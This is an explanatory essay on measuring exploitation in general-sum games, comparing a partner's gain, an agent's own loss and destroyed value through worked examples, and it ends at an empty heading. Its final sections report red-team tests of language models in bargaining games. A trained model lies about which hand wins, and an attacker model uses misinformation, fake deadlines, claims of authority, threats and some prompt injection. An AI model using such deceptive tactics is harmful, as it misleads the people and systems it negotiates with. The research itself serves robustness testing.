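# Exploitation and damage in general-sum games: a partner's gain and an agent's own loss

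## Partner gain, own loss and destroyed value

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a number, called its payoff, for every combination of actions. Chess, a wage negotiation and two cars meeting at a junction are all games in this sense. A player's policy specifies what it does, or the probability of each action, in every situation it might face. When chance or randomised play is involved, "payoff" means the average payoff.

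Suppose that one of two players, the agent, has already settled on its policy. The other player, the partner, may turn out to be friendly, greedy or malicious (a word that implies nothing here about motives). Anyone who relies on the agent will want to know how robust its policy is, meaning how well it holds up against greedy or malicious partners. One could measure how much the partner can gain from the agent, or how much the partner can make the agent lose. In two-player poker these amounts are equal, because one player wins the chips that the other loses. In trade, traffic or shared work they can differ widely.

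A best response is a policy that earns its player the most against a given policy of the other player. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player gains by changing its policy alone. In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and in a zero-sum game that total is zero. In a general-sum game, the total need not be constant. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always matched by an equal loss on the other side, with general-sum games, where players may improve their own results without necessarily worsening anyone else's.

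### Exploitability in zero-sum games

Exploitability, a standard measure of weakness in zero-sum games, is what a best-responding opponent takes from a fixed policy. For example, an agent might always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Two players who both play well average 0. The best response to this agent is to always play paper, so the agent scores −1 every round and its exploitability is 1.

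Researchers define exploitability either as the agent's loss or as the opponent's gain. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the agent's loss, which is the game value (the agent's payoff when both sides play optimally) minus the agent's payoff against a best-responding opponent. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses the opponent's gain, which is the opponent's best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff. The two formulas agree because the game is zero-sum. If the game value is v for the agent, it is −v for the opponent, and if the agent actually gets x, the opponent gets −x. The opponent's gain, −x − (−v), therefore equals the agent's loss, v − x. Timbers and colleagues also define the best response as the reply that minimizes the agent's payoff, while the Shapley-value paper defines it as the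 reply that maximizes the opponent's, and these definitions are equivalent in a zero-sum game.

A simulated robot game illustrates the equality between a partner's gain and an agent's own loss. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents against fixed policies that had learned by playing against copies of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes. The blocker trained against the fixed runner never stood up but won 86%, apparently because seeing it on the ground disrupted the runner's policy. Every episode has exactly one winner, so the increase of 39 percentage points in the blocker's win rate measures both its gain and the runner's loss.

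Exploitability is known to be a coarse measure even in zero-sum games. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Still, there is no dispute in these games about what the worst opponent is trying to do.

Researchers have kept to zero-sum games partly for that reason. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) chose them for their "obvious adversarial goals". It expected policies from positive-sum settings, where players can profit together, to be easier to exploit because they may have learned to cooperate in an exploitable way. Gleave and colleagues gave a different reason: in collaborative games such as driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A driver who makes good time has to count on oncoming cars to keep to their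 lane, and another driver who is willing to crash can always hurt her. Both are fair reasons for choosing an easier test bed, but they leave a gap in the standard measure, because it is not obvious what an adversary's goal should be when a crash can hurt both drivers.

### Own loss, partner gain and the difference

For general-sum games the loss and the gain need separate names. Both count from a reference outcome, a pair of payoffs that stands for how things would have gone without the mistreatment. Let the reference outcome give the agent a₀ and the partner p₀, and let the agent's policy, when it meets the partner in question, yield a for the agent and p for the partner. Then:

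- Own loss: L = a₀ − a
- Partner gain: G = p − p₀
- Destroyed value: D = L − G

Another reference outcome, such as an equilibrium of the game in place of a fair bargain, would change the numbers.

Substituting the definitions gives D = (a₀ + p₀) − (a + p), so destroyed value is the fall in the two players' total payoff. In a constant-sum game, both totals equal the same constant for any policies and any reference outcome, so D is always zero and L always equals G. This is why exploitability needs only one number. In a general-sum game the totals can differ, so an evaluator cannot determine L from G alone.

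In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual first example, two suspects can each stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, they get a year in prison each, and if both confess, they get three. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets five. Count each year as −1, and suppose the agent's policy is always to stay silent. With mutual silence as the reference outcome, a partner who confesses moves from −1 to 0 and the agent moves from −1 to −5. The partner's gain G is therefore 1, the agent's own loss L is 4 and the destroyed value D is 3. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* treats exploitation by rational partners, who raise their own payoff and lower the cooperator's, as the central danger for unconditional cooperators.

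G can also be negative, when the partner loses by doing harm. A supplier who burns down a customer's warehouse and goes to prison for it has a negative G and inflicts a large L, and D exceeds L because the supplier loses too. D can be negative as well. A hiker who breaks a cabin window to escape a blizzard gains far more than the owner loses, so total value goes up.

Economists of crime have long subtracted an offender's gain from the victim's harm. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, writes the net damage to society from an activity as D(O) = H(O) − G(O), where H is the harm, G is the offenders' gain and O is the number of offences. He mostly analyses the range in which further offences add to the net damage, because the case for outlawing an activity is strongest there. The quantity defined above applies the same subtraction to two players instead of a whole society.

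Becker also shows, in a footnote on theft, how easy it is to misjudge G. Thieves spend time on their work, buy tools, risk prison and sell through fences, who must also be paid. Becker argues that if theft is a competitive trade, these costs add up to roughly the market value of the loot. The thief's net gain is then close to zero, and D is close to the victim's entire loss. Using the gross gain would put D at zero, because the thief has what the victim lost. The definitions above use payoffs, so G must be net of whatever the partner spends to get it.

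### A worked example with three rankings

This constructed example uses numbers chosen to make the measures differ. The agent is a buyer with three policies to choose from, and the partner is its supplier. The supplier can deal fairly, overcharge, sabotage the arrangement at little loss to itself, or sabotage it whatever its own loss. Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the partner's.

| | Deal fairly | Overcharge | Sabotage cheaply | Sabotage at any cost |
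|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (6, 6) | (4, 8) | (0, 5) | (−2, 0) |
| Policy 2 | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | (−3, 3) | (−5, 0) |
| Policy 3 | (6, 6) | (1, 6.5) | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) |

The fair deal, (6, 6), is the reference outcome for all three policies, so results with an honest supplier would give no reason to prefer one policy over another.

An exploiter is a partner that maximises its own payoff and is indifferent to the agent's. It overcharges whichever policy it meets, because the 8, 7 or 6.5 it earns that way is more than the 6 it would earn honestly and more than anything it could earn by sabotage. A spiteful adversary is a partner that minimises the agent's payoff regardless of its own. It always sabotages and earns nothing. These two partners give three scores, and a lower score means a more robust policy.

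| | Partner gain under the exploiter | Own loss under the exploiter | Own loss under the spiteful adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Policy 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

Policy 3 is the most robust by partner gain, because a greedy supplier gains only half a unit from it. Policy 2 does best by own loss under the exploiter, losing only one unit, and policy 1 does best by own loss under the spiteful adversary. Each policy ranks first on one score and last on another. More careful measurement would not change these rankings, because the payoffs are exact. The scores measure different things, so anyone choosing a policy must decide which score is relevant.

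Against policies 1 and 2, the exploiter's overcharging only transfers value. The total stays at 12 and D is zero, so intuitions from poker hold. They fail against policy 3, where the exploiter gains 0.5, the agent loses 5, and 4.5 units are destroyed. The supplier's motives don't explain the size of that loss. It overcharges to gain the extra half unit, not to hurt the buyer, and would do the same if the buyer lost nothing. An evaluator who looked only at the partner's gain would give policy 3 the highest rating, and one who looked for damage only where there was malice would also miss the loss.

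Copper theft has the same structure, and here both the gain and the loss are measured in money. The City of Winnipeg's *Arrest made after multiple businesses targeted in copper thefts* (2025) describes about three weeks of thefts from air conditioning units at a church, a synagogue and several commercial buildings. The damage came to about $90,000, and the copper was worth less than $5,000. If the reference outcome is no theft, L is about $90,000, G is below $5,000 and D is above $85,000. Accounting for the thief's time and risk, as Becker suggests, would make G lower still.

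The figures for telephone cable are similar. NPR's *Thieves are targeting the world's copper. This phone company is fighting back* (June 2026) estimates that one recovered pile of cable might fetch a few hundred dollars at a recycler. Todd Swenson of AT&T, the American telephone company that owned the cable, said the damage could cost tens of thousands of dollars to repair. He also said that thefts rise directly with the price of copper, as one would expect if the thieves want money and have no grudge against the company. Thieves often cut fibre-optic lines too, because they look like copper ones. These lines contain no copper for the thieves to sell, but the company still has to repair them.

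The ranking of the three policies depends on which published measure of robustness an evaluator uses. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) studies strategies for playing against opponents who make mistakes, and tests how those strategies perform against an opponent who makes none. It reports exploitability for zero-sum games. For general-sum games, it reports the agent's own payoff against a best-responding opponent, with ties broken in the agent's favour. In the buyer's case those payoffs are 4, 5 and 1, so policy 2 ranks first, as it does when the policies are ranked by own loss under the exploiter.

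*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines exploitability in yet another way. For a pair of policies, it is the average of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's policy stays fixed. It is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that the supplier currently deals fairly and that the buyer has only its three policies. The buyer gains nothing by switching, since all three give it a payoff of 6 against an honest supplier. The supplier could gain 2, 1 or 0.5, depending on the buyer's policy. The averages are therefore 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and policy 3 scores best. This is a valid measure of distance from equilibrium, but it leaves out the buyer's loss of 5, so a reader who took "exploitability" to mean vulnerability to harm would draw the wrong conclusion.

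### Why the payoffs need a common unit

Subtracting G from L assumes that the partner's payoffs and the agent's are measured in the same unit, which game theory by itself does not guarantee. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) gives the example of a game with payoffs in dollars. Multiplying one player's payoffs by five does not change her best responses, because every difference between her payoffs grows by the same factor. So for most purposes, theorists can treat the original game and the rescaled one as interchangeable.

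Destroyed value changes when one player's payoffs are rescaled. If we multiply the supplier's payoffs by ten and leave the buyer's alone, the exploiter earns 65 by overcharging policy 3 and 60 by dealing fairly. It still overcharges, and the buyer still loses 5, but G rises from 0.5 to 5 and D falls from 4.5 to zero, as if the waste had disappeared. Against policy 1, G becomes 20 and D becomes −18, as if overcharging had created wealth. The ratio of the buyer's loss to the supplier's loss also depends on the units. Relative to the fair deal, when cheap sabotage is used against policy 1, the supplier loses 1 and the buyer loses 6, a ratio of 6. After the rescaling, the supplier loses 10 and the ratio is 0.6. Even whether a game is constant-sum depends on the units. If we multiply one player's points in rock-paper-scissors by ten, the payoffs no longer add up to a constant, though neither player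 has any reason to play differently.

Rescaling the partner's payoffs does not change either own-loss score. Both scores use only the agent's payoffs once the partner's choice is known, and rescaling changes neither the exploiter's choice nor the spiteful adversary's. The ranking by partner gain also stays the same, provided that the same factor applies to every policy. For example, 20, 10 and 5 are in the same order as 2, 1 and 0.5. The choice of scale determines the answer only when someone compares the partner's units with the agent's, by subtraction or division.

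Tewolde describes another change that preserves best responses, but this one alters the agent's losses. It adds a fixed amount to a player's payoff whenever the *other* player makes a particular choice. Suppose an insurer pays the buyer 10 whenever the supplier sabotages at any cost. The payment does not depend on the buyer's policy, so the buyer's best reply to each of the supplier's moves is the same as before. The supplier's payoffs are also unchanged, so every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. But the spiteful adversary now does better to sabotage cheaply, and the buyer's worst losses drop from 8, 11 and 10 to 6, 9 and 6. Two games can therefore have the same equilibria but differ in how much damage a partner can do, so an evaluator needs the payoffs themselves.

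Money is the obvious common unit, and it works well enough for the copper thefts, where the repair bill and the scrap price are both in dollars. But if a rich person takes a hundred dollars from a poor one, the transfer is zero-sum in dollars and quite possibly a large net loss in welfare, so D can be zero in money even when welfare falls overall. Money also captures some harms only in part. Becker notes that the official American estimates he used put the cost of murder at the victims' lost earnings, which leaves out any value that society places on life itself. In a simulated game, the designer picks the payoff numbers and may have scaled each player's to make training easier. The agent's own loss is still meaningful on the agent's own scale, but destroyed value is meaningful only if the designer intended a point for one player to be worth a point for the other.

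## Games in which exploiting and harming are the same act

In the buyer's example, the greedy supplier overcharged and the spiteful one sabotaged. At a two-player poker table, by contrast, a greedy opponent and a spiteful one would play every hand the same way, and the agent would lose exactly what its opponent won. In some other games, greedy and spiteful partners make the same choices, but the partner's gain differs from the agent's loss. An evaluator then doesn't need to know the partner's motives, but still has to measure the agent's loss directly.

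### Constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to a constant c, so when the agent gets a, the partner gets p = c − a. The partner's payoff is therefore highest exactly where the agent's is lowest, and an exploiter and a spiteful adversary have the same best choices against any agent policy. L also always equals G, even when the partner chooses foolishly or generously.

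In a constant-sum game, a partner that wants both to gain and to harm the agent behaves the same way as one that wants only to gain. Suppose the partner will give up as much as w units of its own payoff, p, to cut the agent's payoff, a, by one unit. It then maximises p − w·a. The two payoffs sum to a constant, c, so substituting a = c − p gives (1 + w)p − wc. This is a positive multiple of p minus a fixed amount, so the partner ranks its options by p alone, whatever the value of w. George (2023), in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, uses this argument to prove that the equilibria of a constant-sum game stay the same however much the players would give up to do harm. George adds that the unchanged equilibrium may itself be an attack.

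George's result covers any number of players, but it assumes that each player cares about the combined harm to all the others. If three players share a fixed total, a partner who wants to hurt only the agent can accept a loss to do so, while the third player gains what both of them lose. A purely greedy partner would never accept that loss, so with three players a fixed total no longer makes greed and targeted spite equivalent.

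### Strictly competitive games

In a strictly competitive game, any change of policies that raises one player's average payoff lowers the other's, and any change that leaves one player's average payoff the same leaves the other's the same. This includes changes to mixed policies, which choose among actions at random. The two payoffs need not add up to a fixed total, and researchers long disagreed about whether every such game could be made zero-sum by rescaling and shifting one player's payoffs. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) proved that this is possible whenever the number of actions is finite, because the partner's payoff is then p = μ − λa, where a is the agent's payoff, μ and λ are constants, and λ is positive.

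One of their two proofs starts by rescaling the agent's payoffs and the partner's losses so that each run from 0 to 1. The agent then gets 1 in exactly the cells where the partner loses 1, and 0 in exactly the cells where the partner loses 0. Suppose the two rescaled tables differ somewhere, and consider the cell where they differ most. The players can give the agent the same average payoff as in that cell by mixing between a cell worth 1 and a cell worth 0. Strict competitiveness then forces the partner's average loss to match that cell too, so the average difference across the mixture equals the largest difference between the tables. But the mixture puts some weight on a cell where the tables match, so its average difference must be smaller than the largest. This contradiction means that the tables match everywhere.

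In this constructed example, p = 10 − 2a. In this and all later tables, the agent chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (3, 4) | (1, 8) |
| Bottom | (2, 6) | (4, 2) |

Against an agent that plays Top, both kinds of partner choose Right. With (3, 4) as the reference outcome, the agent's loss L is 2 and the partner's gain G is 4. G is also twice L for any other pair of outcomes. Halving the partner's payoffs makes L and G equal.

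Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the theorem beyond finite sets of actions. They also warn that a game can satisfy the definition for definite actions and fail it once players randomise. Adler and colleagues describe the version restricted to definite actions as "of no interest", but it matters to anyone testing an agent that randomises, as another constructed game shows:

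| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 10) | (2, 9) |
| Bottom | (6, 0) | (5, 8) |

The players rank the four cells in opposite orders. If the agent plays Top, Left is both best for the partner and worst for the agent, and if the agent plays Bottom, Right is both. But if the agent plays Top and Bottom with equal probability, Left gives the agent 3 and the partner 5 on average, while Right gives them 3.5 and 8.5. An exploiter then plays Right, while a spiteful adversary plays Left, giving up 3.5 of its own payoff to reduce the agent's by 0.5. Checking the individual cells of a payoff table is therefore not enough to show that the partner's motive doesn't matter.

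### Games where the players compete one move at a time

In a robustness test, the agent's policy stays fixed and only the partner's changes. For an exploiting partner and a harming partner to make the same choices, the players' interests therefore need to conflict only over changes that one player makes alone. *Unilaterally competitive games* (Kats and Thisse, 1992) defines a class of games in which a player who changes policy while the others keep theirs gains if and only if all the others lose. Two players who change policy together may both gain.

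The prisoner's dilemma belongs to this class. Its usual payoffs in research on repeated play are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Agent defects | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's own payoff and lowers the other's, whatever the other player does. The game is not strictly competitive, because both players prefer mutual cooperation (3, 3) to mutual defection (1, 1).

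Suppose the players meet once and the agent cooperates. The exploiter defects to get 5 instead of 3, and the spiteful adversary defects to leave the agent with 0 instead of 3, so an observer couldn't tell which partner the agent had met. With mutual cooperation as the reference outcome, the partner's gain G is 2 and the agent's loss L is 3. If the agent defects and the reference outcome is (5, 0), a partner that defects too gains 1 and costs the agent 4. The loss is 1.5 times the gain in the first case and 4 times in the second, so no change of units would make them equal in both cases. In a strictly competitive game, this ratio is constant.

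*Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games* (De Wolf, 1999) gives an economic example with the same structure. Several people can each pay towards a public good, such as a park, that nobody can be excluded from using. Each extra unit costs its provider more than it is worth to them, but benefits everyone else. Anyone who contributes less therefore gains at the others' expense, so someone who wants only to gain and someone who wants only to harm the others will both contribute nothing.

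De Wolf also proves that an agent playing an equilibrium policy in such a game gets at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the others do. It can therefore plan as if its opponent were, in De Wolf's phrase, a "cut-throat automaton". The guaranteed payoff may be low. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Iimura (2017), in *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players*, shows that once one player's policy is fixed, the equilibria among the rest are exactly the combinations of policies that minimise that player's payoff. Players who each pursue their own gain can thus do that player as much damage as a coalition formed to harm it.

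Unilateral competition is more than the match between the partners' choices strictly requires. Borm, Estévez-Fernández and Fiestras-Janeiro (2005), in *Competitive environments and protective behaviour*, discuss a wider class, rivalry games, in which a player's best replies to any policy are exactly the replies that hurt the other player most. This is the condition for an exploiter and a spiteful adversary to have the same best choices against every policy. One of their examples is a rivalry game but not a unilaterally competitive one:

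| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (8, 4) | (0, 8) | (2, 2) |
| Bottom | (12, 0) | (4, 4) | (8, 0) |

Middle is always the partner's best choice and always the worst for the agent. But if a new rule prohibited Middle while the agent played Top, the exploiter would choose Left and leave the agent with 8, while the spiteful adversary would choose Right and leave it with 2. A safeguard that blocks only the worst action can therefore make the partner's motives matter a great deal in a game where they were previously irrelevant.

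### Almost strictly competitive games

Robert Aumann introduced a still wider class in 1961, using what he called twisted equilibria. At a twisted equilibrium, neither player can lower the *other's* payoff by changing policy alone, so two spiteful adversaries could settle there. Two exploiters could settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can raise its own payoff by changing policy alone. Borm and colleagues note that the twisted equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a second game, in which each player receives the negative of the other's original payoff.

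A game is almost strictly competitive if it meets two conditions. At least one pair of policies must be both a Nash equilibrium and a twisted equilibrium, and the set of payoffs at Nash equilibria must be the same as the set at twisted equilibria. Raychaudhuri (1994), in *Essays on Game Theory and its Application to Social Discrimination and Segregation*, gives an example that fails only the second condition:

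| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5) | (6, 4) |
| B | (4, 6) | (1, 1) |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium of both kinds. Both choosing B is only a twisted equilibrium. If either player switched, the other's payoff would rise from 1 to 4, so two spiteful players could stay there indefinitely. Two exploiters would both move to A.

Aumann's conditions compare what happens when both players have settled, so they promise little about an agent that plays badly. This constructed game satisfies them:

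| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Bottom | (1, 3) | (0, 2) |

Top with Left is the only Nash equilibrium and the only twisted equilibrium. If the agent plays Top, both the exploiter and the spiteful adversary choose Left. If the agent plays Bottom, the exploiter still chooses Left, which leaves the agent with 1, but the spiteful adversary gives up one unit of its own payoff to play Right and leave the agent with 0.

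Raychaudhuri explains that, as in zero-sum games, each player has at least one "good strategy", which guarantees that player's equilibrium payoff and holds the other player to no more than their own. When the agent uses a good strategy, the partner's own good strategy is both the most profitable reply and the most harmful one. However, evaluators usually test policies produced by a person or a training process, with no assurance that these are good in Aumann's sense.

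Every strictly competitive game is unilaterally competitive, every unilaterally competitive game is a rivalry game, and every rivalry game is almost strictly competitive. Most general-sum games belong to none of these classes, so it helps to be able to tell how far the partners' interests diverge in a given game.

### The shared part and the contested part

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split every two-player game into a game of pure common interest and a zero-sum game. In a cell where the agent's payoff is a and the partner's is p, both players receive the shared part, (a + p)/2. The agent also receives the contested part, (a − p)/2, and the partner receives its negative. The two parts add up to the original payoffs, and the split is unique.

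Applied to changes from a reference outcome, the split separates transfer from destruction. Let S be the fall in the shared part and T the fall in the agent's contested part. Then:

- L = T + S
- G = T − S
- D = L − G = 2S

A transfer, T, adds equally to the agent's loss and the partner's gain. A fall in the shared part, S, adds to the loss and subtracts from the gain. The exploiter therefore maximizes T − S, and the spiteful adversary maximizes T + S. In a constant-sum game S is always zero, so both maximize T. When S varies, they may still choose the same option if it maximizes both T − S and T + S.

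In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The agent makes $3 per customer and the partner makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally, and nobody serves the other place.

| | Partner at the airport | Partner at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
| Agent at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

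Suppose the agent is at the beach and the partner is at the airport in the reference outcome. Both kinds of partner move to the beach, the exploiter because it earns $20 more there. The move costs the agent $300. The transfer, T, is 160 and the fall in the shared part, S, is 140, so the partner gains only the difference of $20.

If the agent is at the airport instead, the two partners choose different locations. The exploiter goes to the beach and earns $200. The spiteful adversary sets up at the airport, which costs the agent $120 and itself $160 compared with the exploiter's choice. S is again 140, but T is −20. The contested part moves slightly in the agent's favour, and all of the harm comes from leaving 200 people at the beach without hot dogs. Whether a partner's motives matter can therefore depend on the agent's policy as well as on the game.

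The split, like destroyed value, requires a common unit, and Kalai and Kalai use money. In the strictly competitive game above where p = 10 − 2a, a move from (3, 4) to (1, 8) raises the shared part from 3.5 to 4.5, although the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

Repeated play can reveal differences between partners that don't show in a single round. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma many times using tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. The reference outcome is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points per round.

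An exploiter now has to consider how defecting will affect its later payoffs. If it always cooperates, it gets 3 every round. If it always defects, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Alternating between defecting and cooperating yields 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average. A patient exploiter therefore cooperates throughout, and both L and G are zero.

An exploiter does best by cooperating only if it values later rounds enough. Let γ be the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now, in a game with no fixed end. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ) and alternating is worth 5/(1 − γ²), so cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which means that γ is at least 2/3. Cooperation is at least as good as always defecting when γ is at least 1/2. An exploiter with a γ between 1/4 and 2/3 does best by alternating, which gives the agent 0 and 5 in turn.

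The spiteful adversary always defects, however patient it is. The agent, which plays tit-for-tat, gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. No other plan does more harm, because once the adversary has defected, it can only make the agent cooperate again by cooperating while the agent defects, which gives the agent 5.

If the number of rounds is fixed and known, the exploiter changes its play only at the end. Over 100 rounds it cooperates 99 times and defects in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond, so L is 3 and G is 2 for the whole match. The spiteful adversary holds the agent to 99 points instead of 300 and gets 104 itself, so L is 201, G is −196 and D is 397. Each side loses about 2 points a round.

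These results are consistent with a theorem of Raychaudhuri's, because tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium policy in the prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, and the theorem does not restrict what partners do against it. That game meets a slightly weaker version of Aumann's conditions, in which every Nash payoff must also be a twisted payoff but not the reverse. Its only equilibrium payoff is 1 per round, from constant defection, so two exploiters at equilibrium do each other as much damage as two spiteful adversaries would. Against tit-for-tat, however, retaliation makes defection unprofitable for the exploiter, while the spiteful adversary's objective does not count the 196 points it loses to retaliation.

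## A partner that maximises its own payoff

A few lines of algebra are enough to find the best plan for exploiting tit-for-tat. Nobody can do that algebra for a language model that negotiates in plain English, so evaluators search for an exploiter instead. They have a partner play against the agent many times and keep the changes in strategy that raise the partner's payoff.

### Searching for a best response

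The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the agent's policy. The agent can still react to its partner, as tit-for-tat does, but the rule that produces its reactions no longer changes.
2. Treat the agent as part of the partner's environment.
3. Search for the partner policy that earns the partner the most on average.
4. Play that policy against the agent in fresh episodes and record both players' payoffs.

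The second step, fixing the agent's policy, makes the search manageable. If the agent kept learning, the partner's best response could keep changing. Once the policy is fixed, each of the partner's actions leads to each possible response with a fixed probability, so the partner faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker who acts, observes the result and acts again. Timbers and colleagues could therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to look for best responses in board and card games. The search can also take fairly little computation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used only a compact neural network to learn best responses to a fixed version of *Solly*, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker.

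Let π be the agent's policy and φ the partner's. The evaluator searches for the policy φ* that maximises the partner's average payoff, p(φ, π), then calculates G from p(φ*, π) and L from the agent's average payoff, a(φ*, π). The search doesn't use the agent's payoff, so L is a by-product of the test.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that can tamper with an agent's observations, actions and rewards. They prove that the best attack on any fixed policy is the solution to a Markov decision process only moderately larger than the original problem. The attacker doesn't need to know the policy in advance, because it can learn the attack by interacting with the agent. Its objective can be anything that depends on what happens, such as making the agent imitate a chosen policy or minimising the agent's reward. The same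 search procedure therefore works for an exploiter that maximises its own payoff and for a spiteful adversary that minimises the agent's. Defence is harder, because if the attacker can tamper with observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

An exploiter maximises its own payoff, so the evaluator has to know the partner's payoff function. This is easy when the partner is a buyer who wants a low price. It is harder when the partner is another driver, because someone has to decide how to weigh saved minutes against a dented bumper. Mistakes in the payoff function can also produce strange exploits. Timbers and colleagues trained a partner that beat a strong Go program by steering it into final positions that the program misjudged. Most computer Go environments don't remove dead stones before scoring. Human players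 would have removed them and counted the same games as wins for the program.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applies the test to language models in a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then simultaneously propose how many coins to take. Their combined payoff is highest if they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to the player who values them more.

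The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to maximise its own reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model was exploiting the large one. It sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and the large model accepted the resulting proposals. A partner trained against GPT-5 nano also learned to exploit its target after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that experiment only once. When they trained a partner against agents that had learned to reciprocate by cooperating with cooperators and punishing greed, the partner learned to cooperate, as a patient exploiter does against tit-for-tat.

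### A profit-seeking attacker against six language models

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on six language models in four economic games. They call the partner the "attacker" and the agent the "target". They measure payoffs as surplus, what a player gets from a deal minus what the deal costs it. In every game the players can message each other, and an episode lasts at most ten turns.

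- **Ultimatum bargaining.** The players divide 100 units. Each has a private cost of 30, so any deal leaves a total surplus of 40. If they reach no deal, both get zero.
- **First-price auction.** Two bidders each value an item at 30 and submit one sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
- **Bilateral trade.** A buyer and a seller negotiate the price of something worth 80 to the buyer that costs the seller 40 to provide.
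- **Provision-point game.** The players decide how much to pledge towards a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. If the pledges fall short, both players get their money back.

The attacker was always GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The researchers didn't retrain it and only searched for a better prompt. In each round, their program wrote three variants of every prompt in its pool, tried each variant against the target, and kept the four that earned the attacker the highest average surplus. Five rounds allowed roughly sixty variants for each target and game. The program received no examples of attacks, and it selected prompts only by surplus, without anyone judging whether a message was deceptive or broke a rule.

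Wang and colleagues then played the original prompt and the best prompt against each target for 20 episodes each. These are the average results in ultimatum bargaining:

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Target after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
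| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

An even split of the 100 units gives each player a surplus of 20, which is about what the attacker earned before the search. Afterwards it earned between 39 and 65. All six targets averaged a negative surplus, although each could have got zero by rejecting every offer.

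The attacker's average surplus rose in all 24 pairings of a game with a target. The smallest increase was 6, against Qwen3-32B in the auction, and the largest was 55.5, against GPT-OSS-120B in the provision-point game. The attacker averaged 70 in the latter, the most the rules allow, which is possible only if it contributed nothing in every episode while GPT-OSS-120B paid at least 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

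The successful prompts mostly produced hard bargaining and misinformation. The attacker opened with extreme offers, invented deadlines, pretended it was unable to concede more, and asked for the lowest terms the target would accept. It also misstated payoffs, claimed to be an official with authority over the negotiation, and threatened penalties for further haggling. Some messages contained fake instructions, known as prompt injection, but Wang and colleagues report that the attacker did not mainly rely on these. A filter for known attack phrases would miss much of the rest, since an opening offer is a normal part of bargaining. The search also kept some honest tactics, including proposals to split the money evenly.

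The final column of the table shows the results of an attempted repair, which the researchers call hardening. They selected the episodes in which a target had lost money and asked the target model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added the rules to the target's prompt and had the target play the same attacker again. Every target's average rose above zero, improving by between 8 and 32 units.

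These improvements are large, but the hardened targets still did much worse than an even split. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 1.55, barely more than it would have made by refusing to deal. The attacker's prompt also came from a search against the old policy. Adding rules to the target's prompt creates a new policy, so measuring how much an exploiter can gain from it requires a new search. Wang and colleagues mention only preliminary evidence that most hardened targets held up against a newly optimised attacker, while a minority needed further rounds of hardening.

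### Gain and loss in the bargaining results

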